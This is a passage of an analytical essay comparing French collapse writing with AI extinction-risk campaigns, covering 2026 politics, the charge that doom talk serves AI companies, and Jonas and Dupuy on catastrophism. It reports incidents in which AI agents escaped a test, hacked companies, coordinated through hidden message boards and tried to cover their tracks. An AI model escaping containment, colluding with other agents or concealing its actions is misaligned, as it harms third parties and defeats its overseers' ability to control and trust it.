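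When an interviewer asked Servigne why his first book with Stevens scarcely mentioned capitalism, a word that Treillet found only twice in nearly 400 pages, he replied that they had wanted to keep to the facts, because everyone has a theory of the causes and people start squabbling over them at once. This neutrality, which Treillet sees as a basic flaw, brought invitations from Catholic priests, soldiers and employers' federations. It widened the audience, but people who agree that there is an emergency may disagree completely about whom to help first.

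AI risk advocates speak of humanity even more than the collapsologists did. Devlin points out that when we think only about the users of AI, we overlook others, such as the people who mine the raw materials, moderate the output or live near the data centres. A sentence such as "AI could kill all humans" leaves them out too. Dubiau similarly complains that predictions of extinction ignore social relations.

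But while Cravatte's Parisian diners could buy their way out of hunger, money gives no protection from a superintelligence that kills everyone. On the advocates' own assumptions, rich and poor really do face the same fate. They are still unequal before the disaster, because if a company builds a dangerous system, its shareholders collect most of the profit while everyone bears the risk. Coxon describes this conflict plainly when speaking of companies "gambling with our lives". Chollet and Felli's objection that catastrophists have no identifiable adversary is much weaker for AI than for the climate, because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

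### Invoking an emergency

People who believe they have only months to save the world may accept a ruler who promises to act. Chollet and Felli trace this idea through half a century of environmental writing. In 1967, the Paddock brothers proposed that the United States decide which countries to feed and which to abandon in the famines they thought inevitable. In 1976, the climatologist Stephen Schneider suggested a fourth branch of government, devoted to "Truth and Consequences", whose members would not face re-election. Jonas went further in 1979, doubting that liberal democracies could take responsibility for humanity's future and supposing that a benevolent, well-informed tyranny would do better. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway later wrote a novel about climate disaster in which Western democracies fall and China survives because of its centralized state.

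Fressoz argues that elites have used the prospect of collapse for two centuries. French liberals invoked it after the Revolution to restrict peasants' use of the forests. In Britain, Malthus argued for cutting aid to the poor so that they would not multiply dangerously. Paul Leroy-Beaulieu justified the plunder of colonial resources by pointing to Europe's foreseeable decline. In the 1990s, consultants to the Pentagon planned for a collapsing global South and hordes of climate refugees. This history does not determine what collapse talk does today, and Fressoz writes that its political function is still undecided. It could rally people to protect the climate, or it could strengthen support for nuclear power and even geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

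The collapsologists rarely asked for a strong state, since they expected the state to disappear. Critics more often accuse them of neglecting the danger of a strong state. Vincent observed that Servigne and his co-authors said little about the authoritarian regimes that might arise from conflicts over land and resources, or about democratic safeguards against them. Treillet noted that they did not entirely rule out unpopular measures, including restrictions on births.

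The emergency is more acute with AI. If an AI can improve itself and escape control within weeks, a parliament may have no chance to respond after the first clear sign of trouble, so advocates want legislators to act beforehand, while the evidence is still in dispute. Much of that evidence comes from tests inside AI companies. Most citizens cannot check it and have to rely on researchers, many of whom work or have worked for those companies. When the 2023 statement on extinction appeared, most of the public could only decide whether to believe its signatories.

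Chollet and Felli argue that the more drastic a measure is, the more its supporters should remember that the future is uncertain, and that nobody should base a present decision on the certainty of a future event. They also say that inaction is a form of action and that democratic decisions always involve taking responsibility for uncertain results, so they are not recommending that people wait. They think democratic procedure spreads the risk of a big decision by making everyone answerable for it.

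Applied to AI, the rule counts against a hasty ban, but at least as much against the companies. Building something that might outthink all of humanity is also a drastic measure, and its supporters also rely on a prediction that the benefits will come and the makers will keep control. No electorate has approved building it. A legislature that imposed a halt would take the decision away from company boards and make the matter more political than it is now.

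Claiming an emergency does not by itself take choices out of politics. If someone reports that the river is rising, the town can still decide democratically what to do, even if it has to decide quickly. The problem arises if that person also asks for powers that nobody can later take back.

### Turning people towards private or inner preparation

In their 2018 book *Une autre fin du monde est possible* ("Another end of the world is possible"), Servigne, Stevens and Gauthier Chapelle compare humanity to a patient with an incurable disease who gets over the shock and makes good use of the time left. Treillet says they recommend an "inner transition", which may include spirituality, and recount their own workshops with a men's group whose founder drew on Carl Jung's psychology. Catherine Larrère likens gatherings of people who expect collapse to Alcoholics Anonymous, which she says has helped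 many individuals but has never solved the social problem of alcoholism.

Mourning can make people accept losses that somebody chose to impose. Cravatte asks whether his readers are supposed to mourn a temperate climate, most living species or the public services for which they still pay taxes. The writer Vincent Mignerot advised people in rich countries to cut their income to about the level of the French minimum benefit and to make no claims on social security. Cravatte argues that a weaker social security system would leave most people less able to cope with disasters and would strengthen private pension funds, which make some of the most destructive investments. He recalls that after Greece's debt crisis, the government sharply raised taxes on heating oil, and many households poisoned themselves by burning furniture and wood from the city to keep warm. In the same period, the government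 was making it easier for developers to damage the coast.

Official environmentalism can also take choices out of politics. In 2015, the United Nations Environment Programme asked people on Twitter for small acts that would help save the planet. Chollet and Felli found that its suggestions included flying with an electronic ticket instead of a paper one. They compare such campaigns with private charity, which relies on generous individuals to relieve poverty and doesn't address its causes.

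Collapsologists answer that people have to accept the collapse before they can radically rethink politics. They also told the Larrères that believers in collapse meet and act together, and that some live in the *zones à défendre*, sites that activists occupy to block building projects. The philosopher Alexandre Monnin admits that believers seldom join a union or a party, but he still regards what they do as politics. Stéphanie Treillet accused the movement of offering ready-made thinking. Latreille (2021), in *Sur la collapsologie, Réponse à Stéphanie Treillet*, thought this charge a little heavy and asked whether every ideology does the same.

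Raphaël Larrère suggests a sensible way to avoid this quarrel. He looks at what people in an occupied zone do, how they practise democracy and how they deal with local and national authorities, and does not care whether they believe in collapse. By this standard, a repair workshop or a shared farm may be political or not, depending on whether its members try to change anything outside it.

Private preparation is less useful for an AI catastrophe than for a societal collapse. *Dossier Collapsologie* reprints Evan Osnos's 2017 report on very rich survivalists in Silicon Valley, but a shelter offers little protection from a hostile AI that is smarter than its owner. Collapsologists can grow their own vegetables; the nearest equivalent for a researcher who fears AI is probably to work on safety at the company that seems most careful. Coxon chose his employer this way, but by the time he resigned,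 he thought that the private response had failed and only a political one remained.

Critics of AI also appeal to private conduct, though not exclusively. Devlin suggests ignoring AI summaries and refusing to generate pointless images, but she points out that such decisions do not give people control over their workplaces or phones. She also praises lawsuits, protests against data centres and letters to members of parliament. Bender and her colleagues offer a reading list to calm anxious friends, which includes a book on how technology workers organize.

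### What the two movements did in politics

By autumn 2026, AI risk advocates had allies in the United States Congress. That spring, Sanders had hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", where one of the speakers was Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower priority, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

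On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further work on the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

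Both sides also put money into the midterm elections that month. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it, and found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Extinction was therefore only one of several AI issues in the campaign, and AI risk advocates cannot take all the credit for making AI political.

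People who draft bills, sue companies and pay for election campaigns are not treating the future as settled or telling their supporters to withdraw into private life. The campaigns of 2026 are about as strong an answer to those two complaints as conduct can give. Bender and her colleagues regret the campaigns' success with policymakers "who should know better". They may be right that those policymakers have believed a false story, but the story has not taken the subject out of politics, since it has sent people to Congress.

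The collapsologists' record is thinner, though they did have a programme. The Institut Momentum published books on the politics of the Anthropocene. In their Le Monde article, Cochet, Servigne and Sinaï proposed replacing France's administrative map with "bioregions", territories with natural boundaries where people would produce more of their own food and energy. They wanted municipalities to run the few remaining vehicles, and towns to be surrounded by fields of mixed crops that people could cross on foot. These are sweeping political demands, since a government would have to abolish departments, take over cars and redistribute land. The three writers did not say which institution would do this or how to defeat its opponents.

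Catherine Larrère thinks this gap follows from the way collapsologists see the world. In her view, they look at the planet as a whole, and when they expect it to fail, they see only the village left and overlook the states in between. She gave her interview during the pandemic, when it was plain that small communities do not train doctors or run hospitals. The Larrères want ecologists to make ecology political again at this middle level. They argue that farmers already know methods that would protect insects and birds, but that the companies and interests that profit from present methods will not give way without a political struggle. Cravatte exempts the collapse writers Corinne Morel Darleux and Renaud Duterme from his criticism because they put questions of power at the centre.

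Going to Congress does less to answer the complaint about "humanity". The San Francisco lawsuit names its adversaries, unlike the New York marchers, but the movement's allies include people who agree about almost nothing else. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and Bender and her colleagues mock the "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions". Such an alliance can hold because supporting a ban doesn't require agreement on who should own existing AI, who should pay workers who lose their jobs to it, or where the data centres should go. Servigne gained his mixed audience in much the same way, by leaving out the causes. This is ordinary coalition politics for a single law, but it becomes a fault if the allies treat every other dispute about AI as a distraction. Surveys could test whether warnings of extinction have that effect on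 the public.

The complaint about emergency and expertise holds up best. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). A US president who declares a national emergency gains special powers, but Sanders was asking Congress to pass a law, which opponents can debate, vote against and later try to repeal. So far, the campaigners have invoked an emergency while using the slow procedures that emergencies are supposed to suspend, but a frightened government might not do the same.

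The campaigners' proposals would also give experts more power. Under the October 2025 statement, the ban on superintelligence could end only with scientific consensus and strong public support. Citizens could therefore veto ending the ban, but only after scientists had reached a consensus. Under the Sanders bill, somebody would have to decide which systems show the forbidden traits, and few people outside the industry can do that.

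Legislatures routinely delegate technical judgements of this kind, as when they let an agency test medicines. They have much less reason to delegate the decision about how much danger is acceptable, for what benefit, and who should be exposed to it. Hubinger's work is a reason to give his estimate of the risk some weight, but he has no special authority to decide whether the rest of humanity should run it.

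## The charge that doom talk serves the AI industry

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10%. Ten weeks later, his employer completed the largest share sale on record. Many critics see a connection because they think predictions of extinction make AI companies richer and more influential, even when the people making the predictions don't intend this.

People who make this charge call such talk criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept a company's boasts about its product but call the product terrible instead of marvellous. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's investors like to hear that the company is developing technology that is amazingly good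 at making people buy things. Anyone who campaigns against Meta's mind control without first checking whether it works is spreading the same story.

Vinsel's definition of criti-hype includes critics outside the industry and does not imply bad faith. In autumn 2026 some writers gave the word a harsher meaning. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the anti-AI campaign Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". On that definition, companies exaggerate on purpose, which is harder to show because it requires evidence of motive as well as of exaggeration.

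The writer Richard Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, stays closer to Vinsel. His essay first appeared in Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also thinks both men acted in good faith. These critics focus on who benefits from the belief. They make four allegations, any of which could be true without the others: that doom talk impresses investors, gives the leading companies a say over the rules, distracts the public from harm that AI already does, and supplies a reason to build the technology at all.

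### Impressing investors

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whatever its author intends. He is responding to Coxon, who had insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt. "If AI can wipe out civilization," Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails." The journalist Thibault Prévost (2024) had already made the case in French in *Les prophètes de l'IA*. He argues that AI start-ups sell investors the imminent end of the world and describe AI as a kind of god, able to save us or annihilate us.

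Advertising a danger would ruin most products. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing in a glossy report that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI companies' version of this "doom trolling". His comparison leaves out what makes the investor argument plausible. Catching fire only makes a truck worse, but a warning about AI can work as a boast because the danger and the usefulness come from the same ability. A system that could run a hostile campaign across the internet could presumably also run a company's accounts.

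Good evidence that doom talk helps AI companies raise money would be investors saying the warnings persuaded them, or a pattern of companies that warn of extinction raising money on better terms than similar companies that don't. Seymour offers weaker evidence. He observes that apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt" the companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. Anthropic's November share sale fits that observation. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares rose 17% on the first day, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026).

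The warnings did not scare investors off. But SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, and Nvidia, whose head dismisses the fear of extinction, has also attracted money easily. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) presents public anxiety about AI as one of the obstacles the company overcame.

Anthropic's own warnings to investors look like better evidence for the charge. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned in its prospectus, filed in October, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Barbara Ortutay (2026) found in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risks filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's.

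The risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence of salesmanship. American companies that sell shares to the public must list what could go wrong, and shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a known danger. The length of the disclosures is also weak evidence. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Madison Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words of risks for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that is not accused of threatening humanity. Anthropic also described the danger as a risk to its own business, warning that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, the results could include accidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation.

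In their letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. The danger is part of the pitch here, because it makes a careful company look like the right one to invest in.

Consumers hear a different message in AI commercials. Serazio studied more than seventy of them and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Those he describes show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Fear may impress investors more than consumers, but that is now easier to test because Anthropic's shares trade every day, and anyone can check whether the price rises when its staff warn of extinction.

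### Influence over the rules

Benoit, writing for the French news site Blast, calls existential risk a deliberately vague idea that lets the AI giants write the rules. The union magazine NVO ran a similar complaint under a headline about why tech bosses want to frighten us. Critics suspect that companies claiming special understanding of the danger will become the government's advisers and then recommend rules, such as costly tests before release, that they can afford and smaller competitors can't.

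Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks their influence starts earlier, with how the debate is framed. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand, and that journalists and politicians are poorly equipped to question it. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god."

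The AI companies' access to the White House is weak evidence that doom talk serves them, because the heads of such large companies would probably get in without predicting the end of the world. Three weeks after Coxon resigned, for example, Dario Amodei stood outside the West Wing while President Trump and AI executives spoke to the press after a meeting on AI. Stronger evidence would be a law that the companies asked for and could easily obey, and that kept others out of the market. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September would instead stop the leading companies first.

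In the midterm elections, the industry's campaign groups also spent money against candidates who wanted strict safety laws, and did poorly. That spending would be odd if talk of extinction reliably produced the laws that companies want. But companies' interests can differ, and one that expects to cope with strict rules better than its rivals might welcome them while the rivals pay to defeat them. The spending is evidence against an industry-wide strategy of encouraging doom talk, but one or two companies could still gain from such talk.

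Opponents of the AI companies have also used the warnings against them. The nonprofits that sued five of the companies in November cited statements by the companies' own leaders about the threat to humanity.

Prévost's publisher, Lux Éditeur, summarizes another suspicion in *Foreign Rights*, its catalogue for foreign buyers. It says that in 2023 the same people who had developed generative AI, and grown richer from it, announced that it could wipe us all out and called for a moratorium. The charge fits Elon Musk best. He had helped found OpenAI, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and launched a competing company a few months later. A pause would have given him time to catch up. The charge does not fit Amodei or OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who warned of extinction that year but did not sign the letter.

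### Distraction from present harms

Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that subvert elections. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks that claims about extinction may create a convenient smokescreen for such dangers, "whether intentionally or not". Prévost fears most for civil society and personal freedoms. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat.

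If talk of extinction works as a smokescreen, people who hear it should worry less about other dangers, or legislators should drop other bills to deal with extinction risk. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, described in a later section, found no such loss of concern. In the midterm campaign, too, candidates mostly talked about jobs, chatbots and electricity bills. Even Jacobin, which published Seymour, covered several dangers. A week before his piece, Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) argued that AI poses existential risks, among which he counts extreme disruption of the labour market, and that managing them means taking on the industry's power. A week after Seymour's piece, Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) described the havoc that AI is already causing.

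Ball's argument that such talk can shift blame from a company to its models is stronger. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many reports described the models as "going rogue", like a silicon serial killer, in Ball's phrase. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the models a route to the internet. Seymour adds that OpenAI had connected the models to software designed for breaking into computers, so they were doing what the company had built them to do.

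Ball complains that even the outside investigators wrote about "coordinators" and "recruiters" among the AI agents, as though the agents had their own staff structure. Readers who see the incident described this way may forget to ask why OpenAI had such poor security.

That is a fair criticism of the coverage, but it does not make the incident harmless. If an ordinary engineering mistake can let models attack another company, the models are dangerous in the hands of any company that makes such mistakes. Some AI risk advocates also blame the companies, as Coxon did when accusing two of the companies by name.

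### A reason to build

People ask why anyone would keep building a machine they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Seymour answers that "the risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't build it with proper constraints, someone worse will build it without any.

The evidence for this part of the charge is good, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Seymour recalls that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of AI, to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which says in its letter to shareholders that it exists partly to avoid the dangers. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the intellectual movement behind many of the warnings, faults journalists for not knowing that this movement helped launch the race for superintelligence.

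Newport thinks the companies are acting dishonourably whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they do, they must stop immediately and use everything they have to stop the others, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. The companies usually reply that they do believe the warnings, but that stopping alone would let less careful people win the race.

This reply can be sound, but it depends on how much a company's presence in the race speeds up its rivals, which is hard to measure. Suppose a careful company thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it stays, and that it would be 25% if the company left and everything else carried on as before. Staying then lowers the risk by five percentage points. But if the rivals would have slowed down without it, and the risk in that slower race would have been 15%, then staying raises the risk by five points. The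 company also has a financial interest in believing that it doesn't speed up the others much.

It could also stay in the race and campaign for a halt that binds everyone. Amodei did part of this when he joined the July appeal to Washington for a way to slow AI development, but Newport would want much more.

People outside the AI companies also want to build superintelligence properly. Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) discusses the plans of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. One plan is to give up the technology for good, as governments have done with human cloning. The forecasters do not favour this plan, apparently because they think it unrealistic. They prefer to slow down and build superintelligence once it is safe, around 2040. Wennerberg suspects that they find the first plan dull because people would go on working, growing old and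 dying as they always have.

### What a speaker's interest proves

A roofer who tells you that your roof is about to fall in would profit from the repair. That is a reason to inspect the roof before paying, but it doesn't show that the roof is sound.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which means odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert then warns you about it, and experts of this kind give such warnings four times as often when a danger is real as when it isn't. You multiply the odds by four and get 4 to 9, or a chance of about 31%. If the warning comes instead from someone who profits from giving it and would have given it whether or not the danger was real, you multiply the odds by one and stay at 10%. Such a warning shouldn't raise your estimate, but it shouldn't lower it either.

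When a speaker has a stake in a warning, we therefore need evidence that does not depend on the speaker. David Futrelle's article in The Nation, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), collects a good deal of it. After OpenAI's first admission, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one case. OpenAI then had to acknowledge that its agents had broken into a German wiki, as Reuters had already reported. According to the researchers who uncovered another attack, the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry use.

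METR, an independent research group that OpenAI had brought in, wrote the fullest account, a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They used secret message boards they had built to plan it and then to try to cover it up, and they left behind tens of thousands of messages.

Futrelle concludes that readers should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. His list is also evidence against the idea of a publicity campaign, because a company that wanted to look dangerous would have announced the raids itself. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems raid only after outsiders had found it, and insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". It had not confirmed several other raids that researchers attributed to it.

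These incidents show that agents can cooperate and conceal what they do, and that the companies have failed to contain them. But there is a large gap between that and everyone dying, and we can't infer from these incidents how likely extinction is. Ball is right to ask how Hubinger arrived at his number.

Seymour also argues, apart from the question of money, that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that the story of extinction depends on forgetting this. In his account, researchers observe that a model behaves as if it had a goal, then treat that goal as a real cause that can produce others, such as avoiding being switched off. If he is right, the danger is smaller than the advocates think, regardless of who profits. But a system can have effects without an inner life, and safety depends on whether it will keep steering towards a result when people try to stop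 it. The agents that hid their tracks after attacking Hugging Face were doing something uncomfortably close to that.

Reassurance can be as self-interested as alarm. Jensen Huang, who dismisses fears about AI, sells the chips that run it. Newport asks the companies to explain the benefits of their tools and affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage. If they did, a sceptic would have the same reasons to doubt them as before.

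### Leaders, employees and campaigners

The charge fits the heads of AI companies best. In September, as Ortutay recalls, Amodei warned that in six to twelve months an AI leading a swarm of agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet. The next month his company, Anthropic, filed to sell shares. He may well believe the warning, but he also gains if investors believe it and conclude that Anthropic is the company to trust with such power.

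The charge fits safety researchers inside the companies less well, because some have resigned, and people do not usually resign from a company to promote it. Coxon left, and within days two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, announced that they were leaving for METR. Hubinger, however, still works for Anthropic, and Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned.

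Critics seldom distinguish between general warnings and specific ones. A company may not object to the claim that AI could one day kill everyone, since it implies that the company's products will become very powerful. It is much less likely to welcome a detailed report on recent failures in its own systems. If a company fired safety researchers for giving outsiders such details, it would be hard to argue that their warnings served its interests. Benoit's complaint about vagueness makes sense here, because the vaguer a warning is, the more easily a company can tolerate it.

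Wennerberg is willing to presume that safety researchers are sincere and that the industry has not compromised them. He asks why so few other people believe this. When he raised extinction at a talk by Paris Marx, the audience laughed. He blames the way researchers speak. In a long, carefully qualified post, the researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a chance of perhaps 20% that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, because they would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Hubinger mentioned the death of all humans in a tone that reminded Wennerberg of someone sharing a fun fact. He thinks most people who believed such things would be out of their minds with fear.

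The researchers' calm tone explains the public's doubts more than it justifies them. Surgeons talk calmly about death, and people don't think they are pretending. The researchers' choice of employer hurts their credibility more than their tone does. Wennerberg remarks drily that Hubinger seems to have come to terms with the apocalypse by becoming a safety lead at a major AI laboratory.

The charge that doom talk is a sales pitch for the AI industry does not fit Stop AI, a protest group whose members have been arrested for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Some lived in homeless shelters when they moved to Oakland to campaign. The charge does not fit MIRI or PauseAI either, because they also want to halt the work on which AI companies' fortunes depend.

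Vinsel's original definition may still apply to campaigners who warn that superintelligence is close. They accept the industry's most flattering claim about itself, and if that claim is false, they are helping to spread it. But their fault would then be believing something false, which can only be shown by arguing about what AI can do. Some of the industry's fiercest opponents object to the accusation for a related reason. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among several ways of debunking AI. They consider the whole approach dangerously inadequate when, in their view, technology companies have allied themselves with the far right and AI is causing an employment crisis.

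### Selling collapse in France

French collapse writers also found a market for their predictions, though a smaller one. In early 2019 the Fnac bookshop at Les Halles in Paris had a whole shelf of books on the subject. There was also a magazine, *Yggdrasil*, and there were workshops where people mourned a dying world together. Knobloch sees a contradiction between announcing the end of the world and relying on people continuing to buy books.

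The sums were modest. About 100,000 copies of *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* had been sold by 2021. If each cost about 20 euros and the two authors received a common royalty of 10%, they shared some 200,000 euros over six years, or less than 17,000 euros a year each. Lectures and later books would add to that. Religious prophecy has paid far better. Knobloch mentions the American Hal Lindsey, who sold 20 million copies of a book predicting the return of Christ.

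Knobloch doesn't think marketing alone explains the French collapsologists' success. They put into words a worry that their readers already had. In a 2019 IFOP poll, 65% of French respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilization as they knew it would collapse in the coming years.

The larger difference is that no industry profits from announcing the end of industrial society. A bank or carmaker that convinced its investors of Cochet's timetable would lose them. A commenter on Newport's post drew a comparison with fossil-fuel companies, which knew that their business posed grave risks to humanity and worked hard to conceal them. Oil's damage to the climate does not make it a better fuel, so the companies had nothing to gain by advertising that damage.

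The speakers also get their authority in opposite ways. Knobloch describes the collapse author as an outsider, like the prophets who had to keep their distance from the society they condemned to be believed. People listened to Coxon because he had been an insider, but critics could use that experience against him because it came from companies with something to sell.

The German writer Oswald Spengler predicted the decline of the West in 1918. After the Second World War, the philosopher Theodor Adorno wrote that Spengler had wanted this decline and had been its agent more than its prophet. This accusation resembles the one against AI companies more closely than anything the collapsologists faced. Critics can make a version of it against Amodei, who is building the technology he warns about, but nobody thinks that Servigne is causing the collapse he predicts.

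The remaining parallel concerns book royalties. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Servigne and Stevens, have written a successful book about a catastrophe that they did not set out to profit from, and people who dislike the message can point to the royalties. The same objection would also apply to Prévost and Marx, who have written books on the other side.

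## The case for announcing a catastrophe in order to prevent it

People who predict a catastrophe usually hope that others will stop it. Defenders of catastrophism therefore think it unfair to judge such a prediction by whether it comes true, as we would judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Hans Jonas gave this defence its classic form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage that appears in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He thought it would be the height of injustice to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly.

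### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

Jonas did not expect the danger to frighten people by itself, because humanity was growing in numbers and wealth when he wrote, and the people its technology might harm had not been born. As Gillouard explains, he concluded that we have to create some of our fear for them ourselves. In his account, people who accept a duty to future generations must first learn the distant effects of their actions and let what they learn affect them. They will then imagine the future victims accusing them and feel remorse in advance, which will move them to act.

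Jonas wanted decision-makers to treat a possible catastrophe as certain, but he did not think it was inevitable. He wrote that people find out what they could have avoided only after seriously trying to avoid it. He thought it premature to declare an outcome inevitable before trying, and he suspected that those who do so want to be on the side of history.

Gillouard sees a weakness in this account, because only people who have already accepted the duty will feel the remorse. Someone who does not care about the year 2100 will never begin the exercise. This matters less for AI. Many advocates expect the danger within their readers' lifetimes, so readers' ordinary fear for themselves and their children should be enough. But that fear requires people to believe in the danger, and Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that they don't.

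### Dupuy's fixed future

Guillin (2020), in *Penser dans la perspective du pire*, says Dupuy was probably the first French-speaking thinker to make catastrophes a subject for philosophy. Dupuy published his book on enlightened catastrophism in 2002, soon after the 11 September attacks. He began with the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that the First World War had seemed to him both probable and impossible until the day it broke out. Dupuy thinks people see every great catastrophe this way. They have the information but do not believe it, and afterwards the catastrophe seems to them to have been inevitable.

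In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy takes an extreme case of disbelief from Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Birkenau, and he quoted an old German adage that things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist. If disbelief is the obstacle, more research will not remove it. Dupuy complains that people ritually invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for care when a danger is uncertain, to argue for more research before anyone acts. He also thinks Jonas relied too quickly on fear, because nobody fears a disaster they do not believe in.

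Dupuy blames this disbelief on the way we picture time. We usually imagine the future as a forking path, with some branches leading to disaster and others avoiding it. As long as there is a safe branch, people expect to be on it, so a merely possible disaster does not move them to act. Dupuy also finds a logical fault in Jonas's advice. Our actions help to produce whatever happens in 2050, but they do not change what will happen into something else, so nobody can truthfully announce a fate and then alter it.

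Dupuy therefore proposes that we think in "projected time", in which the future is fixed. Our actions still cause the future, but it would have been the same if we had acted differently. Dupuy points out that French economic planners used to think this way, although it sounds like fatalism. Roger Guesnerie, a theorist of planning, described the aim as an image of the future optimistic enough to be desirable and credible enough to set off the actions that would bring it about. If planners announce how much steel France will produce in five years and every firm takes the figure as given, steelmakers build furnaces, carmakers build factories that need the steel, and together they make the figure come true.

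Enlightened catastrophism reverses the plan by having people fix their attention on a future repellent and credible enough to make them prevent it. But unlike a plan, a warning succeeds when the announced future doesn't arrive. If people respond to the warning, the supposedly fixed future was false. If they can foresee that they will respond, they have no reason to think it fixed. *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of the book's English edition, quotes two phrases that are hard to reconcile: catastrophes are "ineluctable", and people must predict them "so that they will not come true".

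Dupuy knows this and calls it the Jonah paradox, after Hans Jonas and the biblical prophet, as Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* recounts. God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah runs away because he foresees that the people will repent and God will spare them, which would make him a false prophet.

Dupuy's solution is to add the qualification *à un accident près* ("barring an accident"). People's efforts will keep the catastrophe away, but sooner or later an accident or error could let it through. He treats this accident as part of the fixed future, not as one possibility among several, and calls the catastrophe an improbable fatality. However well people respond to the announcement, they only postpone the catastrophe, so the announcement is never quite false and they have to keep watching for the catastrophe.

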